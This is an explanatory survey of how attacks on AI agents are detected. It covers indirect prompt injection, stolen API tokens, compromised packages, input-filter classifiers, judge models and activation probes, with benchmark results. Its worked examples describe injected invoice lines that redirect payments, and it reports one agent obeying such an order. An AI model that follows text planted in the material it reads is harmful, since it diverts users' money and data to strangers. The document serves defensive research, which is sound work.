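# Detecting security attacks on AI agents, and which attacks leave observable signals

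## AI agents, the attacks on them, and what counts as a signal

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads content, calls tools (programs and services that search, open files, send mail or move money), reads the results, and acts on them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. Its working description is a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user.

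An AI agent reads material written by strangers and acts with its owner's permissions, so outsiders can attack it without a conventional break-in. Detecting such attacks is part of intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that tries to recognise attacks from a system's records. The field dates back to the 1980s, and most of its vocabulary applies to agents, but some of its assumptions fit them poorly.

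### One invoice through the agent loop

An agent that pays a company's suppliers is a plausible example. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting systems and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Paying a bill is also the first task in the banking part of AgentDojo, a test environment in which researchers attack agents that do simulated office work. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts such tasks by how much they leave open. In this one, the user names the action but not its details, so the agent has to find the payee and the amount in the bill.

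Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to pay an attached invoice. The program around the model, called the harness, puts the request in the model's context (the text the model works from), along with standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to open the invoice file. The harness runs the call and adds the file's text, the tool output, to the context. On the next pass the model looks up the supplier in the accounting system, and on the one after that it calls the bank's payment service with an account number, an amount and a reference. After the bank confirms the payment, the model tells the clerk it has gone out. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways into such systems, reduces this loop to planning, selecting a tool, executing the call and updating the state, repeated until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts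 its budget or refuses. An agent's trajectory is its own ordered log of stated reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs for one task.

An outsider has several ways into this run. The invoice comes from outside the company, so its author has already put text in front of the model. The tool descriptions come from whoever supplies the tools. The accounting system and the bank accept calls from anyone who holds a valid credential, whether or not the calls come through the agent. Somebody else may have built the harness, the PDF reader and the model file. Dehghantanha's list of attackers is similar. It includes people who control content the agent may read, people who tamper with the agent's components, people who take over a service it relies on, and outsiders with no special access. It also includes insiders, who pose a different problem.

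### Prompt injection, API exploitation and supply-chain compromise

Prompt injection means getting text into a model's context that changes what the model does. In direct injection, the user is the attacker. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) explains that in indirect injection, the attacker owns or supplies outside material that the agent processes, and the user is usually the victim. The paper cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that became known in mid-2025. Specially written emails could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

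An indirect prompt injection against the invoice agent might be a line in the invoice telling AI assistants to send money to another account first. If the model takes the line for an instruction, this is instruction injection. The invoice might instead contain a passage that imitates a note from the accounting system and gives new bank details for the supplier. If the model takes that passage for trusted data, this is data injection, even if nothing in it looks like a command. Both exploit language models' inability to reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data, a weakness that *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats as a basic property of these models.

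API exploitation is the abuse of the application programming interfaces (APIs) that an agent exposes or uses. An API is the set of calls that one program accepts from others. An attacker can exploit a flaw, use a stolen credential or misuse valid access. For example, a thief could obtain the token that the invoice agent presents to the accounting system and use it to change the supplier's stored account number. The agent would then pay the thief even though it followed the clerk's instructions exactly. Dehghantanha's table of attack routes lists the typical precondition as an over-broad token, which permits more than the agent's job requires.

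A supply-chain compromise reaches the agent through a component it is built from or loads. The component may be a software package, a model file, an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol), or a skill (a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task). If the invoice agent relies on a free package to read PDFs, a malicious update to that package could swap the account number while extracting the text. The money would then go to the wrong account even though the invoice was genuine and the model made no mistake.

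### How the attacks combine

These classes describe how attacks get in, and one attack can use several. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool is both a malicious program and a route for prompt injection, because its output goes straight into the model's context. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, from first access to the attacker's final objective, including persistence and spread to other systems. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 of the 36 studies and real incidents they examined went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they report at least 15. By either count, attacks this long are common among the cases that get written up.

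A case from February 2026 seems to join all three classes. Cline is a coding agent that developers install from npm, the main public JavaScript package registry. Its makers also used an agent to sort problem reports on their GitHub page, where anyone can post. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly combined prompt injection against the sorting agent with a weakness in the project's build system to obtain publishing credentials. The release that followed is better established. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17 someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline, which installed a second program, OpenClaw, that users had not asked for. Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious and reported no evidence of exposed user data.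 SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, a security vendor's analysis, cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, so the link from injected text to stolen credential remains an inference.

If the reported account is right, this attack left traces in three separate places: the words of a problem report, the use of a token at the registry, and a new installation script in a package. The package drew attention first. According to times reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a monitoring system run by the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release stayed up for about eight hours.

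An attack's traces can also appear at different times. *Agents of Chaos*, a systematic review of published attacks (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), treats the insertion of malicious content and its activation as separate events. Of the 34 attacks in the review that targeted agents' stored memory and document collections, 31 took effect only when the agent later recalled or retrieved the planted material. A check made when the material is planted would therefore examine different records from one made when the damage occurs.

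### Attempted and successful attacks

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, adopts the ISO definition of an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. By this definition, a malicious invoice counts as an attack even if the agent ignores it.

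*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injected order to send 50 dollars to an unknown account first. The agent said the passage looked like a prompt injection, noted that the file listed no actual charges, and asked the user whom it should pay. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces a run in which a user asked what a New Year's gift had cost, and one entry in the list of bank transactions contained an order to send money elsewhere. By contrast, the agent in this run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and older open model, followed the order. It also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to complain, and a company that relied on complaints would have missed the attack.

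Getting text into the context does not guarantee that an attack succeeds, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. But according to Brodt and colleagues, getting the text in may be enough when it asks for something the model would do anyway under normal conditions. For example, an invoice agent sends payments all day, so an injected request for one more payment is not an unusual kind of request.

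The distinction also changes what a detector's score means. Suppose 100 invoices contain an injection and the agent obeys five of the injections. A detector that scans invoices is scored on all 100 attacks, while one that checks for diverted payments is scored on only five, so it can get a perfect score without flagging the other 95 attempts. Percentages from the two detectors should therefore not be ranked together.

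### What a signal is, and where it can appear

A signal is a record that is more or less likely during an attack than when there is none. The further the ratio of P(*r* | attack) to P(*r* | no attack) is from 1, the stronger the signal from record *r*, regardless of how alarming the record looks. The invoice agent calls the payment service in almost every run, attacked or not, so a payment alone provides almost no information. A payment to an account that is missing from the supplier file is a signal, though an imperfect one, because honest suppliers change banks. The absence of a record can also be a signal. If the agent nearly always looks up the supplier before paying, a run without the lookup deserves attention.

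These records can appear in six places, and an attack may leave a useful record in several, one, or none of them.

| Place | What the records hold | What a diverted payment might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | Invoices, emails, web pages and tool descriptions, as the model receives them | A sentence in the invoice addressed to AI assistants |
| Model internals | The numbers (activations) that the model computes while it processes text | A pattern that tends to accompany obedience to text inside a document |
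| Tool-call log | The name, arguments, order and output of each call | A payee account that does not match the supplier file |
| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, connections made | A PDF reader that contacts an unknown server |
| Access logs | Which credential called which interface, when and from where | The agent's token in use from an unfamiliar address |
| Component metadata | Versions, publishers, signatures, build records | A new release with an unexpected installation script |

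Not everyone can observe the signals in every row. A company that rents its model through an API normally sees the text that goes in and out but not the activations, and the bank's access logs belong to the bank. Each signal also reveals some attacks better than others. When the compromised PDF reader swaps the account number, the text and the model's activations look ordinary because the model receives a normal invoice with a plausible number.

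### Detection rates and the threshold

A detector turns signals into a decision. Most detectors compute a score for each case, which may be a document, a tool call or a whole run, and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, these rates are P(*s* ≥ *t* | attack) and P(*s* ≥ *t* | no attack).

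In a hypothetical test with 100 attacked invoices and 1,000 harmless ones, a detector with a low threshold flags 90 of the attacked invoices and 50 of the harmless ones, for a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With a higher threshold, it might flag 70 attacked invoices and 5 harmless ones, for rates of 70% and 0.5%. The company would then stop a tenth as many honest payments but miss 30 attacks instead of 10. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once; that requires a better detector. Because a detector that flags everything catches every attack, a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

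Researchers often plot the two rates against each other over all thresholds and report the area under the curve. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. But a company has to run its detector at one threshold, and two detectors with the same area can catch quite different shares of attacks at the low false-positive rates a payments office could tolerate. The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

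### Signatures and baselines

Intrusion detection has two classical forms, signature detection and anomaly detection, and a general model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987 underlies many systems of both kinds. Signature detection, also called misuse detection, compares records with descriptions of known attacks, such as a phrase from earlier injections or the fingerprint of a malicious package. It tends to produce few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. It can in principle catch a new attack if the attack looks abnormal and normal behaviour is narrow enough to describe.

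The code of a conventional program limits what it can do, so abnormal behaviour can often be detected. In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji recorded the system calls of several common UNIX programs, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting a process. They collected normal behaviour both by exercising a program in as many of its normal modes as possible and by tracing it in live use. Short sequences of calls were a good way to tell normal from abnormal operation.

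An agent can take a much wider range of actions, and it may not repeat them even on the same task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools averaged 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Arguments scored 0.52 on vague requests and 0.72 on well-specified ones. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and others from the same period, but newer models vary too. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which tested four models over 8,000 runs, the average number of different action sequences on identical inputs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Such counts overstate the variety somewhat because, as *GraphACM*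 (2026) notes, an exact comparison treats two runs as different even if one only adds a step.

All of this variation occurred without an attacker, when agents repeated the same tasks. In real use, an agent that processes invoices gets a different one each time, so its normal behavior presumably varies even more. A detector that flags every unfamiliar run will raise many false alarms, but loosening it enough to avoid them could let attacks pass as normal variation.

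Still, variation between runs does not affect all baselines equally. In Yagubyan's runs, the arguments that varied were largely search queries, date formats and the wording of messages, and the variation did not predict failure. There is no reason for a model to rephrase an account number. A baseline of which accounts the company pays may therefore be reliable even if a baseline of all the agent's behavior is not, at least until the company adds a new supplier.

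### Published attacks and real ones

Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources up to July 2026 and identified 284 distinct attacks. The largest class is attacks on tools, MCP servers and the agent's actions, with 70. Prompt injection accounts for 57, and skills and the supply chain for 51. The rest involve memory and retrieval (34), computer-use and coding agents (24), backdoors (19), communication between agents (18) and the manipulation of goals and plans (11). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.

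The class of 70 is defined by a manipulated tool interface, such as a misleading tool description. It is not a count of API exploitation, and using a stolen bank token, for example, would not belong in it. The ranking also depends on the unit. Prompt injection comes first by number of sources, with 38 of the 98 against 21 for the tool class. Attacks are also hard to count consistently. Before they reconciled their lists, the review's two coders had recorded 280 and 251 attacks, with only 164 of 367 identifiers in common.

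More importantly, these figures count attacks that researchers have described, not incidents. Truong-Le and colleagues say their figures don't measure prevalence or severity. Researchers publish attacks because they are new, so the counts don't reflect how often attackers reuse old ones that work. Pustozerova and colleagues find few documented incidents relative to the large academic literature, and report that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks optimised against a model.

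That finding needs some care because it rests on studies from 2023 and 2024, before companies gave agents much to do. Two of the three cheap methods, supply-chain compromise and stolen credentials, can also be used to attack an agent. Prompt injection can be as simple as typing a sentence into an invoice, which costs about as much as a phishing email. Criminals may have drawn the same conclusion, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for injecting prompts into agents.

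## Screening the text an agent reads

The most direct defence against a malicious invoice is to check it before the agent reads it. An input filter is a program in the harness that looks for injected text in each tool output before it enters the model's context. It works while the agent runs, unlike scanners that check skills and packages before installation. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls input filters the easiest defence to deploy because they need no change to the agent or the model.

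### How a filter handles one invoice

Suppose the invoice agent opens a long bill and the PDF reader returns 1,800 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Many filters use a classifier that accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so the filter cuts the text into windows. If the windows overlap, a sentence at the edge of one can appear whole in the next. The classifier scores each window, and the filter combines the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, take the maximum in a web-page detector they developed at Perplexity, an AI search company:

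*s*(*x*) = max *f*(*w*), over all windows *w* of the text *x*

Here *f*(*w*) is the classifier's score for one window. Using the maximum means a single line on the last page counts as much as one at the top, whereas an average would dilute it. But every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

If *s*(*x*) is below the threshold, the harness adds the invoice to the context and the run continues. Otherwise, the harness drops the text, or stops the task and asks a person. Chen and colleagues' filter replaces a flagged page with a notice, and the agent carries on without the page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes layered systems, in which the filter doesn't block flagged text but sends it to a slower second check, such as a larger language model. A false alarm then adds about a second of checking instead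 of making the task fail.

Some filters don't split long text into pieces before checking it. Liu ran fifteen detectors as their documentation prescribes, and most discarded everything beyond their limits, which ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens. An injection on the last page of a long bill would never reach such a detector.

### Keyword rules, trained classifiers and judges

A keyword rule is a form of signature detection that flags text matching a fixed pattern. Rules are fast, and it is easy to see why one fired, but they also flag harmless text, such as a newsletter that quotes an injection. Liu's comparison includes no keyword rules, and Chen and colleagues used theirs to collect suspicious pages for study. They ran 25 patterns and a classifier on pages that a browser agent visited over a year, which yielded about 1.09 million distinct candidates. A panel of three frontier models found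 a real attempt to redirect an agent in 58,036 of them, or 5.3%. Because the candidates came from both methods, 5.3% is not the accuracy of either. But the classifier alone flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if it had caught every confirmed injection, roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged would have been false positives by the panel's standard.

A trained classifier is a small language model further trained on texts labelled harmless or injected, so that it outputs a number instead of prose. It can generalise beyond fixed phrases but may still rely on them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three classifiers so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then ran them on 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46% of these, and the two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and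 13%.

A judge is a general-purpose language model that answers a question about the text. Liu gave two models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score came from the probabilities the model assigned to its first word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A judge can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers cannot. For example, an instruction to pay a supplier is normal if the user asked to pay that supplier. But Biswas points out that an injection can target the judge as well as the agent, because the judge also follows instructions.

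Judges also cost more, and larger ones still raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues prompted sixteen models to classify 18,350 web pages, half of which contained attacks, without telling them the user's task. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall scores but flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8% to 4.8% but missed more attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify at least a quarter of the pages. The frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages, compared with about $0.18 for the researchers' own small classifier.

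Even so, a model run as a separate check can catch injections that it would follow while doing a task. Chen and colleagues also had fifteen of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own inputs

Developers usually test detectors on prompts and documents, but an agent mostly reads records, lists and confirmation messages. Liu therefore tested fifteen detectors and two judges on the text that tools return to agents.

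To get harmless examples, he ran the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each task, without a language model or an attack, and recorded the outputs. This gave 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. The same procedure gave 1,533 harmless outputs from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

To get injected examples, Liu placed attack text wherever AgentDojo allows it, repeated the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. His first attempt had searched the outputs for the attack's wording. Because AgentDojo breaks long lines differently when it formats an output, that search labelled every output carrying one common attack as harmless, and correct alarms would have counted as false ones. τ-bench has no designated place for attacks, so he added instructions from another benchmark,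 InjecAgent, to product names, which an outside seller could plausibly write. He also tested on BIPIA, which inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

For each detector and test set, Liu chose the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in that set. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance. It can also make the results unstable. The main AgentDojo test has 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determine the threshold.

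The columns on clean outputs and stopped tasks in the table below use each detector's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged | Clean AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
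|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 3.1 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
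| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 97.9 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

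PIGuard catches 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks, the best result on that benchmark, but only 2.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Horizon-Labs leads on both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100%, but catches little more than a third of the BIPIA attacks. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. The rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, so a company can learn something about a detector's false alarms from a test on another agent.

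PIGuard's low AgentDojo score is partly due to the threshold. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Its area under the curve is 0.83, but almost none of the attacks score above the highest-scoring harmless outputs.

The judges did not beat the best classifiers on either agent benchmark. The Llama judge's 55.3% on AgentDojo is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine its threshold. Giving the user's request to a small classifier didn't help either. Sheltron has an undocumented input for the request, but using it reduced Sheltron's AgentDojo detection from 20.1% to 9.0%.

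All the attacks in this comparison are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and adaptive attackers lower published detection rates sharply.

### Why the form of the training data matters

According to Liu, a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, with and without attacks. None of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test appear in that data, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them. But the test attacks come from the same generator as the training attacks and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables.

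PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool output. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing attacks that were not. Training on an attack's wording did not improve detection in these tool outputs, although the comparison rests on only nine unseen attacks.

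Biswas found a similar effect when moving the same instructions between settings. ProtectAI v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were inside a document. Length alone did not cause the drop, since the score was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary prose around the instruction and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in every setting, so it seems to miss them because of their mild wording.

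Liu's positive example is Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. His search of five of its training datasets found no verbatim text from the test attacks. But Sheltron's developers also used agent-style inputs, and it catches only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, while the two Prompt Guard 2 models, whose documentation mentions no such training, catch 61% and 69%. The form of the inputs is the best available explanation, but the evidence comes largely from PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors that disclose enough training data for an audit.

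### Attack goals that filters miss

The AgentDojo attacks all try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes injections that change how the model answers the user's question, and others that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. The unrelated tasks are the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, flags 93% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 1 flags 39%, and no other detector or judge in Liu's breakdown exceeds 20%.

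Detectors differ on the other goals. Sheltron catches 87% of the injections that alter the answer but only 16% of those that insert active malicious code. The Qwen judge catches 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. Liu asked the judge about unrequested actions and tasks. A different question might have caught more of the injections that alter the answer, but also raised more false alarms.

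Biswas tested 150 injections that change the form of the output, for example by making the model translate or encode it. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. His headline finding is that detectors make these mistakes with near-total confidence, but this follows partly from his method, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any missed attack had to score below them. The average score over all the attacks, caught or missed, is better evidence, and for the larger Prompt Guard 2 it works out at about 0.003. Few of these attacks get borderline scores, so a company would not catch many more of them by sending borderline cases to a human.

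The attacks that detectors missed could still work. Biswas ran his injections against two small Qwen models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, missed attacks succeeded about as often as detected ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a filter should flag harmless instructions. Biswas left out BIPIA's requests for things like book recommendations, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. Liu counts a failure to flag similar requests as a miss. An invoice agent that follows such a request diverts no money, but it still lets a stranger's text steer it. Injected false data is even harder for these filters to detect, because it may contain no instruction.

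### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

A false-positive rate per output understates the disruption, because an agent reads several outputs per task and one alarm can stop the whole task. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability *q*, independently of the others, a task with *n* outputs stops with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of the clean AgentDojo outputs. There are 339 outputs in 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. If false alarms were independent and a single one stopped a task, about 71% of tasks would stop (1 − 0.699<sup>3.5</sup>). Liu measured 69.1%. For PIGuard, the same calculation gives about 70%, but the measured figure is 59.8%. Such a gap would arise if false alarms clustered in the same tasks or if the number of outputs varied between tasks.

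By this formula, even a 1% false-positive rate per output would stop 18% of tasks with 20 outputs, compared with about 3.5% of tasks with 3.5 outputs. To stop only 1% of 20-output tasks, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output. The share of its alarms that are real would depend on how rare attacks are.

Even routine outputs can cause false alarms. PIGuard gives its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that says only that a password has been updated. Tests on ordinary prose would not reveal this problem. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 raised a false alarm on only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, but on 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs.

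When a filter wrongly flags clean text, dropping the text and letting the agent continue may lose about as many tasks as stopping the agent. Chen and colleagues tested this approach by putting their filter in front of a browser agent. The filter flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of clean tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The loss would have been about the same if every flagged page had ended its task.

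### Retraining on new attacks

When a detector misses a new kind of attack, its developers can add examples of it to the training data. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tried this with WARD-2B, a detector for agents that browse the web. Their attack pages display a pop-up that looks like an ordinary sign-in, security or permission notice but has a button that leads somewhere malicious. The original detector hardly helped, and the pages still compromised an agent that works from screenshots in 91.5% of runs and an agent that also receives a list of page elements in 87.0%.

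Retraining on the attack pages reduced both figures to 0%, but it also made the detector raise more false alarms. On similar pop-ups with a legitimate notice and no malicious payload, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and from 1.1% to 76.7% for the other. On harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark, it rose from 0% to 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively. The retrained detector apparently treated pop-ups in general as suspicious. The drop to 0% would also be less impressive if the researchers tested the detector on the same pages they used to retrain it.

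Better training data may reduce this trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained their detector on pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. For an attacked page *x*<sup>+</sup> and its clean copy *x*<sup>−</sup>, training minimises

½[BCE(*f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*<sup>−</sup>), 0)] + λ log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) + *f*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the correct label. The last term penalizes the detector when the attacked page does not score at least *m* higher than its copy, and λ sets the weight of this term. A detector can't reduce this penalty by reacting to the page's topic or layout, because both pages share them.

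The resulting detector flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages and caught about 98% of attacked ones. That is a much better balance than WARD's after retraining, though the results are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on pages from the same collection as its training data, and Liu's results for PIGuard show how much such a test can overstate a detector's accuracy.

### Page formats and languages

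An agent may receive the same web page as HTML code, simplified Markdown text, an accessibility tree (the structured outline that screen readers use) or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues produced all four from each page and checked that the injection survived in every one. When tuned for few false alarms, their detector caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but only 83% to 84% in Markdown and the accessibility tree, with false-positive rates between 0.8% and 1.2%. These detection rates are calculated from their published scores.

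The format affects detection of some attacks more than others. In Markdown, the share of attacks caught dropped by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that assign the model a new role, override its preferences or advertise a tool, but by only 4 points for plain commands to ignore previous instructions. Attacks in screenshots can be even harder to detect. GPT-5.4 nano caught only about a quarter of them, compared with roughly 90% of attacks in the accessibility tree, where it also raised many false alarms.

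Checking several formats finds more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best text format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. But this rule also combines the false alarms from all three.

Small changes in how text is presented can also affect a detector's false-positive rate. AgentDojo returns records in which a label, such as "message", precedes each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the attacks it caught at its default threshold. Removing the labels is therefore an easy way to reduce false alarms, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, too few to make it a good detector for agents.

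There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Chen and colleagues' collection covers pages in dozens of languages, but attackers mostly write in English. In about a quarter of the pairs of page and injection, the two share no language, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. Of the 9,175 injections in the test set, 8,350 contain English and 314 contain Spanish, but only 18 contain Korean, 16 Arabic and 4 Hindi, so a detector could miss every Hindi injection without a noticeable change in its overall score.

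### Reading activations and attention

A detector can use what the agent's own model computes when it reads the text, instead of examining the text with a separate program. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and updates the list in each layer.

This line of work goes back to *Get my drift?* (2024), which introduced TaskTracker. The researchers recorded the model's activations after it had processed only the user's task, and again after it had processed the task together with outside text, then examined the difference. If the clerk asks the agent to pay a bill, the model's representation of its task should change little when the bill contains only charges, but shift when it contains a new task. The researchers initially wrapped the text in a prompt that drew the model towards any instructions, but found that this might not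 be necessary.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a recipe for agents that take many steps. At the point where the model has read everything so far and is about to reply, the researchers record the activations **h** in one layer and rescale them to a common range. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

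*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*, and *p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The value *p* is the estimated probability that the model has read an injection. To fit the probe, the researchers collect labelled examples, with *y* = 1 for an injection and *y* = 0 otherwise, and adjust the weights **w** and the constant *b* to minimise the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Kale and Vishwanath fit a separate probe to each layer of a language model and leave the model itself unchanged. Each probe estimates the probability that the model has read injected text, and the training penalty is large when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct label. They report that these probes reach an area under the curve of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out data. The labels don't record whether the agent obeys the injected text, so a high score does not mean that it will.

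A model's attention weights are another internal record. When the model processes a token, components called attention heads assign these weights to earlier tokens to set how much each one contributes. Kale and Vishwanath describe a 2025 method, Attention Tracker, that uses heads whose weights shift toward an injected instruction. In the invoice agent, such a head might normally give most weight to the clerk's request but shift to a line in the bill when that line gives a command.

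Both approaches need access to the model while it runs, so a company that uses a model through an API has to switch to an open model that it hosts itself or rely on the provider's own probes. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so a new model requires a new probe. Running a probe adds very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

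### Probes that follow the conversation or the formatting

A probe can use any difference between its positive and negative examples. In the standard evaluation, the positives are the moments just after an agent has read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in their position in the conversation, and an injection usually makes the tool output longer.

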